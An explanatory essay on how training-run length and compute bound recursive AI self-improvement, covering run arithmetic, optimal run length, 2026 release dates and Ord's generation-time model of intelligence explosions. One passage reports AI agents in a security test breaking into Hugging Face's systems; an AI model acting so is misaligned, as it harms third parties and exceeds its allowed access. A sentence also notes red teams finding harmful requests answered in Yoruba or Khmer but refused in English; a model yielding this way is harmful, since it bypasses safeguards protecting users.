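# How training time and compute limit AI improvement through successive models

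## The argument that training time limits self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system helps produce a better one, which then does the same. If each round speeds up the next, progress accelerates, perhaps sharply. A common objection is that training takes time. Laboratories train today's AI systems on thousands of chips for weeks or months, so an AI that has designed a better successor still has to wait for the training to finish. How much that wait slows the process is now a practical question. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the means to pace automated AI research. According to the think tank IFP, the signatories claim that the companies are close to fully automating that research.

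In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design machines better than itself, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". This reasoning does not determine how long each step takes. Good forecast that the first ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not exist within the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, but he declined to speculate about its descendants, asking "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" If a machine designed a better one in an afternoon but the better one took half a year to build, the building time would set the pace of the explosion.

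### How laboratories make a model

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them to turn input text into output text. Nearly everything the model can do depends on the weights, which a training run finds because nobody can write them by hand. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on a mid-sized reasoning model, describes the stages of training in detail.

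The first stage is pretraining. Microsoft's engineers set most of the weights to small random numbers and then trained the network on 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, code, books and papers. At each step, the model predicts each next token in a batch of text, and the training program measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Each batch held 134 million tokens, so the run took roughly 224,000 updates. These had to happen one after another because each update starts from the weights the previous one produced.

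Mid-training came next. It added 3.55 trillion tokens with more science, mathematics and code, and extended the length of text the model could handle. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), this stage serves more to prepare the model for later training than to teach it new knowledge. It cites an experiment called OctoThinker, in which the same reinforcement learning recipe greatly improved the reasoning of Qwen, whose mid-training data included plenty of worked reasoning, but failed entirely on Llama, whose data lacked it. Later training can apparently build only on habits the model learned earlier.

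Post-training is everything after that. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a group of answers to the same problem, a program or another AI scores them, and the training software makes the above-average answers more likely. Microsoft AI did this separately for three specialist copies of the model, one for science and mathematics, one for programming with tools, and one for helpfulness and safety. The team then trained a single model on the specialists' outputs, a technique called distillation, and finished with a short round of reinforcement learning.

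Testing overlaps with training. Red teams, groups who try to make a model misbehave, found for example that one model answered harmful requests in Yoruba or Khmer that it refused in English, so the developers added safety training in the affected languages. When a model fails a test, its developers may train it further, which lengthens the wait for a finished successor.

Engineers cannot always install a better design in the old model, because the old weights sometimes do not fit. Between the fourth and fifth versions of Microsoft's design, the network went from 66 layers to 78 and each layer became wider, so the new network had a different number of weights in a different arrangement. Other improvements, such as cleaner data or a better rule for updating the weights, act through training, so they have no effect until a training run has used them. In both cases, the result is usually a successor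 with a new set of weights.

An AI that changes itself in place faces no such delay. A model working as an agent runs inside a scaffold, ordinary software that feeds it prompts, gives it tools and passes on its output. An agent with permission to alter its scaffold can rewrite a prompt or add a tool and run under the new version seconds later. It might also adjust its own weights with a little extra training. A self-edit is any change that an AI makes to its own prompts, tools, code or weights and that takes effect without training a successor.

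In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) counts both self-edits and training runs as recursive self-improvement, but says their speeds differ greatly. Designing a better scaffold can take seconds, designing better pretraining takes months, and a successor to the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips might take decades. Ord calls the time one cycle of improvement takes the generation time. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* argues that recursive improvement is a broad research process in which specialised tools automate one task after another, rather than a single "monolithic entity" rewriting itself. If that is right, the process will include both self-edits and training runs, and the question is how much of the improvement depends on the slower training.

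### The arithmetic of a training run

The length of a run depends on how much arithmetic it contains and how fast the chips get through it. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a chip. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues write total training compute as training time multiplied by the number of processors, their peak speed and their utilisation, meaning the fraction of peak speed that the run achieves in practice. Solved for time, this gives:

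duration = total FLOP / (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. *Estimation*, a methods guide from the research group Epoch AI, gives a typical range of 30 to 50% for large runs.

A training run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, would take about 116 days at 40% utilisation. Together the chips would perform 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, so the run would need 10⁷ seconds. This is consistent with the weeks or months that large runs have taken.

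The formula roughly matches Microsoft's figures. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that the total FLOP equals six times the number of parameters (weights) times the number of training tokens. For each token, each weight is used in two operations, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction, and calculating the corrections takes about four more. Microsoft's model is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its weights for any one token, so the rule counts only the 35 billion active weights out of a trillion. By this rule, the pretraining took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. On 8,192 chips with a peak of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and roughly 20% utilisation, the formula predicts 18 days. Microsoft AI reports that failures, restarts and slowdowns took up 51 hours, a tenth of the total, which implies a run of about 21 days, or 19 without the lost time. Much of the remaining gap probably comes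 from the rule of thumb, which leaves out some operations that Microsoft counts.

Each generation's training takes calendar time and uses up a share of a laboratory's chips. The formula helps to separate these two limits. Chip use is easiest to count in chip-days, where one chip-day is one chip working for one day. The table shows variations on the 116-day example.

| Run | Duration | Chip-days |
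| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 chips, 40% utilisation | 116 days | 11.6 million |
| 200,000 chips, 40% utilisation | 58 days | 11.6 million |
| 200,000 chips, 30% utilisation | 77 days | 15.4 million |
| 100,000 chips, 40% utilisation, half the FLOP | 58 days | 5.8 million |

Doubling the number of chips halves the training time but uses just as many chip-days, or more if the larger cluster is harder to keep busy. For a laboratory that owns 250,000 such chips, one generation takes about 13% of their annual capacity, however the laboratory schedules the work. Seven generations would take almost 90%, leaving very little for experiments or serving customers, and an eighth would not fit. This second limit matters most in what researchers call a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software at an accelerating pace while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed.

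Halving the FLOP eases both limits, and better algorithms can do that. Researchers describe their effect with the idea of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, relative to a reference date. Microsoft AI uses a version of this that it calls efficiency gain. The team first trains a series of models of increasing size with its current design and fits a curve to the results:

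L = A × C^(−α) + E

Here L is the model's prediction error, C is the training compute, and E is the error that remains however much compute is used. The constants A and α set how high the curve starts and how fast it falls. The curve gives the compute the old design would have needed to reach the same error as a new design. The efficiency gain is that figure divided by the compute the new design used. At a gain of 1.3, the old design would have needed 30% more compute. The gain from the second version of Microsoft's design to the final one was 1.69, so the older design would have needed about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the final run, which used 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

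A laboratory can use such a gain to train an equally good model sooner, or a better model in the same time. But less arithmetic does not guarantee a shorter run. Microsoft compared its chosen layout with a variant that was slightly more efficient in FLOP (a gain of 1.03) but took longer to train (a gain of only 0.82 in training time), because it used the chips less efficiently with the software the team had.

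### The four premises

According to this argument, AI-driven progress cannot go much faster than a sequence of training runs allows. Slow training runs alone do not establish this. The argument depends on four premises, each of which could be false.

1. Large gains in capability need a new training run. Ord finds it very unlikely that a fixed model could take off by redesigning its own scaffold over and over: it would make some improvements and then run out of them. The premise would be false if self-edits kept producing large gains round after round. A single impressive jump would not be enough to refute it. A good deal also depends on what counts as a new run. Fresh post-training on an existing pretrained model skips what is usually the largest stage, so the claim that large gains need new pretraining is much stronger, and easier to refute, than the claim that they need some training.

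2. Nobody can make a run much shorter without giving up the gain. The terms of the formula show where this could fail. Utilisation offers the least room, since going from 40% to a perfect 100% would shorten a run by a factor of 2.5 at most, and among 22 models for which it had figures Epoch AI found a rise of only about 1.1 times a year. More chips, faster chips and more efficient algorithms could each do more, although the updates would still have to follow one another in order. The premise would be false if some combination of these cut runs from months to days while the successors improved as much as before. If the time saved came entirely from extra chips, the limit on chip-days would still stand.

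3. The gain from one generation to the next is limited. Without this, slow training would be compatible with very fast progress. The 116-day run in the example leaves room for about three generations a year. If each doubles some measure of capability, a year brings an eightfold improvement, and if each multiplies it by ten, the same three runs bring a thousandfold one. The premise would be false if AI researchers, working through the months while a model trains, could pile up enough improvements to make the next model better by a very large factor.

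4. Small, cheap experiments cannot stand in for full runs. If they could, an AI might try out thousands of ideas on small models while a large run was under way, and put everything that worked into the next one. Training time would then delay the use of discoveries without much delaying the discoveries themselves. In favour of the premise, Microsoft AI reports that the apparent benefit of a new idea or dataset often shrinks as the compute budget grows. Yet the same team chooses its designs by testing them on a ladder of smaller models, the smallest with about a hundredth of the final model's active parameters. The premise would be false if results at that scale reliably showed which changes would help at full size, and by how much.

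## How long a training run and a model generation last

The 116-day run in the example is only part of the wait for a successor. People who write about AI progress often confuse the length of a run with the generation time or the release interval. The generation time is one full cycle of improvement, including the run and the time researchers, human or AI, spend developing ideas, preparing the data, code and chips, doing the post-training and testing the result. The release interval is the time between two public launches. The generation time sets the pace of recursive self-improvement, but outsiders find it hard to observe because laboratories announce launches and keep most other dates private.

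Launch dates can be a misleading guide to when a model was trained. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman recalls that GPT-4 finished training in about August 2022. OpenAI held it back for about six months and released it in March 2023. In the meantime, at the end of November, the company launched ChatGPT with an older model, GPT-3.5. Brockman saw that launch as a way to test the company's servers. The two launches were three and a half months apart, even though GPT-4 had finished training before the first one.

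### Runs have grown longer

Run length is easier to study, because some developers report it. Emberson and Edelman (2025), in *Frontier training runs will likely stop getting longer by around 2027*, analysed 38 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest by training compute when it came out. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of run length against publication date and found that run length had grown by a factor of about 1.4 each year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.3 to 1.5. At that rate, runs become more than five times as long in five years.

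Developers chose longer runs even though their clusters became much faster over the same period and could have repeated an old run in far less time. They used both the extra speed and the extra months to perform more computation. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. Large runs of 2024, such as the one for Meta's Llama 3, took up to about 90 days. If the trend continued from there, the largest runs of 2026 would take about six months.

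### The longest run worth doing

Emberson and Edelman expect the growth to stop soon, because a very long run begins with chips and algorithms that are out of date by the time it ends. The argument comes from *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022). The paper considers a developer with a fixed budget who needs a model by a deadline, T, and must choose a time, S, to buy chips and start training. A developer who starts later can buy better chips but has less time to use them.

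Suppose that the arithmetic a dollar of chips performs in a year grows smoothly at a continuous rate g. Something that grows by a factor of k each year has g = ln k, the natural logarithm of k. A run that starts at time S then performs this much arithmetic per dollar by the deadline:

C = H₀ × e^(gS) × (T − S)

H₀ is the performance of a dollar's worth of chips at time zero. To find the best starting time, differentiate with respect to S:

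dC/dS = H₀ × e^(gS) × [g(T − S) − 1]

This is zero when T − S = 1/g, so the best length for the run is 1/g. Delaying the start by a week makes the chips slightly better for the whole run, by the same percentage however many weeks remain. It also uses up one of those weeks, which is 1% of the time if 100 weeks remain and 10% if only ten do. A developer with a distant deadline therefore gains by waiting until the two percentages are equal.

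Better algorithms enter the formula in the same way. Their efficiency multiplies the arithmetic to give effective compute, so the two growth rates add. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve 3 times a year and that the performance of chips per dollar improves 1.35 times:

g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.10 + 0.30 = 1.40

The best length for a training run is 1/1.40 years, or 8.6 months. The 90% interval runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months, and much of that width comes from uncertainty about algorithms, which may improve by a factor of 2 to 6 a year. Emberson and Edelman estimate that real runs, which are getting longer, will reach this limit in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

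The answer depends heavily on what the developer gains by waiting. The table compares the 2022 results with the later one.

| What improves while the developer waits | g per year | Longest worthwhile run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips (2022) | 0.28 | 3.55 years |
| Chips and algorithms (2022) | 0.82 | 1.22 years |
| Chips and budgets (2022) | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budgets (2022) | 1.85 | 6.5 months |
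| Chips and algorithms (2025) | 1.40 | 8.6 months |

Two of these results are close to nine months, but for different reasons. The 2022 figure of 9.1 months assumes that budgets grow by a factor of about 2.8 a year, so a developer who waits can spend much more. The 2025 figure excludes budget growth because developers can add newly bought chips to a run that has already started, so they don't need to wait for the money before starting. It is still short because it uses a much higher estimate of algorithmic progress. The 2022 estimate of algorithmic progress was only about 1.7 times a year, based on a 44-fold gain over seven years in image recognition.

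Growing budgets still favor shorter runs when a developer can add chips during a run. In May 2026, Epoch AI extended the 2022 report to cover a developer who keeps adding new chips but must choose the algorithms at the start and keep them. With the 2022 growth rates, the best run length is 10.2 months. Solving the same equation with the 2025 rates for chips and algorithms and the 2022 rate for budgets gives about 6.6 months. When budgets grow fast, chips added late in a run perform most of the computation, so the developer loses less by starting later with better algorithms.

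All these figures are upper limits. They show when a longer run stops being worthwhile, but they don't set a minimum length. In the formula, effective compute also falls slowly as a run is shortened from the best length. With the same budget and deadline, a run of half the best length achieves 82% of the maximum effective compute, and a three-month run achieves 67% of what an 8.6-month run would. A developer with another reason to hurry, such as a competitor's launch, can therefore make a run much shorter than the limit with a modest loss of effective compute.

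### Testing the rule against past runs

In 2023, a group of students working with Epoch researchers tested the rule on records of past training runs. They started with 746 runs but could use only 95, mainly because most records did not include the run's length. The longest of the 95, from 2019, took 4,320 hours, or six months. This exceeded the strictest version of the limit, which by then stood at 5.4 months, but not the other versions.

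Many other theories would also predict runs of less than nine months, so the students looked for signs of the trade-off itself. If developers were trading time against better chips, the longer runs in any given year should have used less cost-effective chips. The students found no such pattern except in 2016, for which they had only four runs. The average run used chips that were about two and a half years out of date and performed roughly half as much arithmetic per dollar as the best available. The students concluded, with more than 95% confidence, that the model did not describe how developers chose the length of their runs.

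Some of the model's assumptions help to explain this. New generations of chips arrive every year or two, so a developer planning a three-month run usually gains nothing by starting a month later. The model also counts the full price of the chips as a cost of a single run, although a laboratory can keep using them afterwards. If a laboratory could rent any number of chips for any period, its best strategy under the model would be to wait until just before the deadline and then rent an enormous number for a very short time. In practice, limits on how many chips can usefully work on one run would prevent this. People associated with EleutherAI, a group that trains open models, told the students that hardware and software progress was too unpredictable for researchers to plan around.

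Sevilla and colleagues had already argued that the limit would hold even if developers didn't plan this way. If many laboratories start runs at different times, the one whose run was closest to the best length will have the most compute-intensive model in any quarter, and the others will fall behind. This argument is convincing for very long runs but much weaker for short ones, because the flat peak means that a laboratory that finishes early loses little. After seeing the students' results, an Epoch researcher suggested that developers mostly weigh how much a model is still improving against the attention and market share they lose by releasing it late. The researcher still expected runs to stay under about a year as long as chips and algorithms keep improving at recent rates.

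The limit is therefore a plausible ceiling, but the theory behind it poorly describes how developers decide. The students' sample ended in 2023, so it cannot show whether developers plan differently now that a single run can use more than 100,000 chips.

### What happens to the limit when progress accelerates

The formula takes the rate of progress as given. In an intelligence explosion, AI researchers would increase that rate, which would shorten the longest worthwhile run. The next table keeps the improvement in chips at 1.35 times a year and assumes faster progress in algorithms. "Twice as fast" means that a threefold gain takes six months instead of a year.

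| Algorithmic progress | Gain in efficiency per year | Longest worthwhile run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Present rate | 3 times | 8.6 months |
| Twice as fast | 9 times | 4.8 months |
| Five times as fast | 243 times | 2.1 months |
| Ten times as fast | 59,049 times | 1.1 months |

If algorithms improved at ten times the present rate, g would be 10 × ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 11.29, and the best length for a training run would be about 32 days. If the stock of chips also stayed fixed, as in a software intelligence explosion, only algorithmic progress would count, and the best length would be 33 days. Both are well below the three months that the researcher Tom Davidson assumes for a training run when he models an accelerating process.

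Under these conditions, a developer who kept to 8.6-month runs would have less than 1% of the effective compute of a 32-day run by the deadline. The long run would have eight times as long to compute, but it would have started with algorithms nearly a thousand times less efficient.

The long runs of the 2020s are therefore partly a result of how slowly algorithms have improved, and developers would not necessarily keep them that long during an explosion. This weakens the second premise, that nobody can make a run much shorter without giving up the gain. But the calculation assumes fast progress. AI researchers would have to find a threefold improvement about every five weeks without waiting for the results of long runs, and according to the fourth premise they can't. The formula also leaves out what happens before and after the run.

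### Release dates in 2026

OpenAI has released models so often that its launches alone might suggest that a generation lasts a couple of months. The commentator Alan Thompson, who keeps a record of these launches, gives all but the last of the dates below in *GPT 6* (Thompson, 2026). The last comes from *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026).

| Release | Date | Days since the previous row |
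| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | 97 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 29 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 77 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 17 November 2026 | 75 |

From GPT-5.2 onwards, the average interval between releases is about eight weeks, though the figure depends on which models are counted. OpenAI also released two cheaper models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, between September and November (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Counting them would make the last interval much shorter.

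The clearest case of new pretraining is GPT-5.5, codenamed Spud internally. Three weeks before its release, Brockman described it as "a new base, as a new pre-train", and said it brought together perhaps two years of research. According to the AI Agent Knowledge Base wiki page *GPT-5.5 'Spud'*, pretraining ended on 24 March 2026 at OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas. If that is right, post-training and testing took only 30 more days.

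GPT-6 Astra very probably had new pretraining too. When Stratechery asked Brockman, he declined to discuss the model's internal details but said it came from OpenAI's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. Astra's system card, OpenAI's report on its capabilities and safety, describes alignment improvements that go back to "the composition of our pre-training data". A change to that data normally affects a model only if the model is trained on the new data.

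Thompson estimates that Astra's pretraining began in about January 2026 and ended in about July. Six months would fit Epoch AI's trend well, but the starting date is uncertain. On 12 March, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company was training at Abilene what he thought would be the best model in the world. Thompson takes that model to be GPT-6, but it could just as well have been Spud, whose pretraining at the same site reportedly had 12 days left.

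GPT-6.2 Astra looks more like an update built on an existing model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before GPT-6 Astra came out, mentions large reinforcement learning runs for "future versions of Astra", including one restarted on 28 August. OpenAI does not say that this run produced GPT-6.2, but the timing fits. GPT-6.2's knowledge cutoff is 18 May 2026, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra*, a page about the launch on the software directory TrustList. If OpenAI had started pretraining from scratch after September, it could have included much newer text.

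A minor release can improve on its predecessor almost as much as a major release does on some tests. Rojas reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work with many steps. By the figures in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra scored 5.7 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the same test, although it made far larger gains on some other tests.

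Anthropic released models even more often. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Claude Model Lineage 2026* lists seven public milestones between 24 November 2025 and 9 June 2026, an average of one every 33 days. Four were successive versions of the Opus model and one was a new version of the smaller Sonnet. The other two were a restricted preview of a more capable model, Mythos, and Claude Fable 5, the first model in a new generation. The names and dates don't show how many of the seven involved new pretraining.

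### Why frequent releases do not prove short generations

The intervals between OpenAI's releases have not kept shrinking. The shortest was the 28 days before GPT-5.4, and the next four were 49, 77, 56 and 75 days. Some writers treat release intervals as evidence that recursive improvement is already speeding up. Zero Shot Press' *The Recursive Loop* counts four major OpenAI releases in the six months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.3-Codex, and argues that the interval shrinks as each generation of AI contributes to the next. It also reports that GPT-5.3-Codex helped with its own development.

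Even a steadily shrinking interval between launches would be weak evidence about the generation time, because a laboratory can develop several models at once. If each model takes a year to develop and the laboratory has six or seven under way at different stages, it can launch one every eight weeks. Doubling the number of projects would halve the interval, but each project would still take a year. The laboratory needs less compute if several of the models share one pretrained model and differ only in their post-training.

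Spud and Astra illustrate the difference. They came out 133 days apart, but that interval would be a full generation only if Spud had helped plan Astra's training. If Thompson's dates are correct, Astra's pretraining started more than two months before Spud's ended, so Spud came too late to influence the design of the run. If Astra's pretraining instead began as soon as Spud's had finished, Spud would have had only days to change the plans for a run on more than 100,000 chips. Spud could still have helped with Astra's post-training or fixed problems during the run, which would count as part of a generation, but the dates don't support a full one in four months.

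Launch dates can also make a generation look longer than it was. A model can start helping with research as soon as it works well enough for the laboratory's staff, which may be long before the public can use it. An internal version of Astra produced the mathematical results that OpenAI announced on 1 August, a month before the launch. Later in August, still before the launch, an OpenAI researcher told TIME that Astra could take an idea for an experiment, write the code, run the experiment and return the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* includes a chart of output by the company's engineers that marks the start of internal access to Mythos Preview separately from its release.

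Safety work can also lengthen the generation time. After AI agents in one of OpenAI's security tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" and says that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August. These delays slowed internal research as well as the launch, and faster pretraining would not have avoided them. OpenAI's new model monitoring also adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

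Preparation time is harder to measure. A successor that needs a larger cluster has to wait for it to be built, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each further tenfold increase in a laboratory's computing stock adds about a year to the time between planning and use. A successor trained on existing chips avoids that wait but still needs new ideas. The two years of research behind Spud suggest that some ideas take much longer to develop than any training run lasts, though researchers can work on many at once.

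The OpenAI dates suggest that a successor with new pretraining takes roughly five to eight months, excluding any time for research and preparation. Pretraining takes four to six months if Astra is typical, and post-training and testing take another one or two. At that pace, a developer could produce between one and a half and two and a half successors a year.

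## What a minimum generation time rules out

AI researchers might raise the number of successors a laboratory can produce each year, but each generation would probably still take some minimum time. According to Ord, that minimum would rule out capability becoming infinite by a definite date, which many mathematical models of an intelligence explosion predict, but progress could still be fast.

### Growth to infinity in the continuous model

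The usual models treat capability, A, as a quantity that rises smoothly at a rate set by its present level:

dA/dt = k × A^r

Here k sets the overall speed, and r determines how the rate changes as capability grows. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the rate, so A grows exponentially with a constant doubling time. If r is below 1, growth is slower than exponential. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, always by the same factor. The doubling times then add up to a finite total, just as 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... adds up to 2, so A reaches infinity at a definite date, an event mathematicians call a singularity.

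The equation comes from an economic model of research:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is its productivity. The exponent λ measures how much adding labour helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, L grows in proportion to A, which measures how efficiently the AI uses those chips. Substituting A for L gives the first equation, with r = 1 + λ − β.

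Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate this model's parameters in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They average historical estimates for three fields of AI research, which gives λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 and therefore r = 1.39. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast as today after about 17 months, and the infinite series of doublings ends after 19 months. The estimates are very uncertain, and in two of the three fields the 90% interval includes values at which progress would slow down instead.

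Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real infinity. The model must stop describing reality before the date at which it predicts one, though the equation could still fit much of the growth.

Researchers studied such equations long before language models existed. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the computing power a dollar buys initially doubles every four years, and that the rate of doubling is proportional to the size of the computer science community, including any artificial members. Once the machines matched the human community, the doubling time would fall to two years, and every new machine would shorten it further. The equations then reach infinity at a date that depends on spending. If the yearly budget could buy machines equal to the whole human community at the starting price, this took about four and a half years. With a tenth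 of that budget it took 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21 and a half. Cutting spending a hundredfold therefore made the wait less than five times as long. Solomonoff called infinity "a bit high" but thought that growth by a factor of at least 100 in the 11 years was very likely.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec then asked how strong the feedback has to be to produce a singularity. He assumed that computers produce knowledge at a rate proportional to their total power. If that power grows in proportion to knowledge, knowledge grows only exponentially. If it grows as the square of knowledge, knowledge becomes infinite in a finite time. In the proportional case, the tenth unit of knowledge takes about a tenth as long as the first, and the total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., grows without limit. In the squared case, the tenth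 unit takes about a hundredth as long, and the total time, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ..., never exceeds 1.65 times the time taken by the first unit.

Four years later, Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, showed that any r above 1 leads to a singularity, although an r very close to 1 puts it far in the future. He also found a case between exponential growth and a singularity. If dA/dt = A × (1 + log A), capability grows as a double exponential (its logarithm grows exponentially), which is far faster than exponential growth but keeps A finite at every date.

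### Counting the generations

In all these equations, an improvement speeds up research the moment it exists. In a laboratory, it may have to wait for a successor to finish training. Ord therefore replaces the smooth curve with steps:

A(n+1) = A(n) + f(A(n))

A(n) is capability after n generations, and the next generation adds a finite amount, f(A(n)). Generation n takes time T(n), so it finishes at time T(1) + T(2) + ... + T(n).

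The main theorem is that capability goes to infinity in finite time if, and only if, two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total.
- Capability grows without bound from one generation to the next.

Capability can grow without limit in a finite time only if the generation times have a finite total and capability has no ceiling. If the total is infinite, the laboratory completes only finitely many generations by any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite. If capability has a ceiling, it stays below that ceiling however many generations there are.

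To see why they are enough together, suppose the generation times add up to 180 days. Because capability grows without bound, for any level of capability, some generation passes it, and that generation finishes within the 180 days. Capability therefore goes to infinity by day 180.

Enormous gains cannot make up for generation times that fail the first condition. Suppose every generation takes 90 days, capability starts at 2, and f(A) = A². Capability rises to 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442 after 360 days, and it remains finite on every later date. The corresponding continuous model, dA/dt = A² with time counted in units of 90 days, reaches infinity on day 45, halfway through the first generation.

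Small gains are enough to produce a singularity if the generations shorten quickly. Suppose they take 90, 45, 22.5 days and so on, and each adds 1 to capability. The times add up to 180 days, so capability grows without limit as day 180 approaches.

Now suppose that no generation can take less than seven days. The first four generations are unaffected and take 168.75 days in total. The fifth would have taken 5.6 days but now takes seven, as does every later one. The laboratory completes 32 generations in the first year and about 52 in each year after that. Capability rises by 32 in the first year instead of becoming infinite on day 180.

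Even without a minimum, generation times may fall too slowly for a singularity. If generation n takes 90/n days (90, 45, 30, 22.5 and so on), the total time grows without limit, so there would be no singularity. The laboratory would still complete 31 generations in the first year and about 1,870 by the end of the second, when each would take little more than an hour.

### What an infinite capability would mean

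The figure of 3,263,442 has no meaning without a scale, and researchers have no agreed scale for intelligence. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose progress looks roughly linear in Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, but exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. This is because the rating is a logarithm of those odds. Similarly, the logarithm of capability in the 90-day example roughly doubles with each generation, so it grows about exponentially, while capability itself grows faster than that. Whether progress is faster than exponential can therefore depend on the scale a researcher chooses.

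Whether a singularity occurs depends much less on the scale. When a quantity grows without bound, so does its logarithm, so both reach infinity on the same date or neither does. One exception is the average time between an AI's mistakes, which becomes infinite when the AI reaches 100% reliability, an impressive but possible achievement. Ord thinks that a popular measure from the evaluation group METR, based on the length of tasks an AI can complete, works similarly. If that measure went to infinity, it would show that the AI had mastered the kinds of task in the test, but other AIs could still be far more capable.

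### Why doubling time is a poor guide

Published figures on AI progress usually give a doubling time, which combines the length of a generation with the size of its gain:

doubling time = generation time / log₂(gain)

If a generation takes 90 days, the doubling time is 90 days when capability doubles and 45 days when it quadruples. The next table applies the formula to the example with f(A) = A².

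| Capability | Gain | Generation time | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 6 | 3 times | 90 days | 57 days |
| 6 to 42 | 7 times | 90 days | 32 days |
| 42 to 1,806 | 43 times | 90 days | 17 days |
| 1,806 to 3,263,442 | 1,807 times | 90 days | 8 days |

The doubling time roughly halves with each generation and will eventually fall below any limit. The constant generation time still makes a singularity impossible, though someone who saw only the last column might conclude that one was a few weeks away.

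Ord makes the same point with an AI whose capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If this pattern continued, capability would be proportional to e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite at every date, even though such rising growth rates would imply a singularity on the usual continuous model. Measurements over a limited period therefore cannot show whether there will be a singularity, because that depends on later generation times.

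### How an explosion would lose speed

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could shrink towards zero. He expects quick changes such as scaffold redesign to run out unless the model itself changes, so training new models is likely to remain part of the process. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* describes training as the shortest of the delays in AI development and building chip factories as the longest.

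If there is a floor, and each generation multiplies capability by about the same factor, an explosion would go through several phases:

1. Humans do the research, and capability grows exponentially.
2. AI takes over more of the work and shortens the generations. The growth rate rises, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. The generation time reaches its floor. Growth is exponential again, but at a much higher rate than before.
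4. Capability approaches some upper limit and levels off. The limit might come from the training data, the chips or the basic design of the AI, and could be well below the highest intelligence that is physically possible.

The third phase could be extremely fast. If every generation doubles capability, capability grows 16-fold a year with a generation time of 90 days, and by a factor of about 4.5 quadrillion with a minimum of seven days. Growth that fast could hardly last a year, so either the gain per generation would shrink or the fourth phase would begin almost at once.

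The fourth phase might begin before generation time reaches its minimum. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models research that becomes ever harder as capability approaches a frontier. Progress accelerates as long as each advance speeds up research by more than it raises the difficulty of the next. If the boost from each advance is limited, the growing difficulty eventually outweighs it, and the acceleration ends. A major scientific advance could move the frontier further away and allow another period of acceleration.

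### How much progress a floor still allows

Any minimum generation time rules out a singularity, even one second, which would allow more than 31 million generations a year. The theorem therefore puts almost no limit on how much AI could improve in a year. That depends on how long the minimum is and how much each generation gains.

If algorithms improved ten times as fast as they do now, they would become 59,049 times as efficient every year. A laboratory limited to two generations a year could keep up that pace only if each successor were 243 times as efficient as the last. With 52 generations a year, each would need a gain of only 24%. A minimum generation time of six months would therefore be a serious obstacle if a 243-fold gain is out of reach, while a minimum of one week would hardly matter. Chan and colleagues recognise that long training runs could limit progress even if the gap between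 generations grows, but say there is no direct evidence on how strong the limit is.

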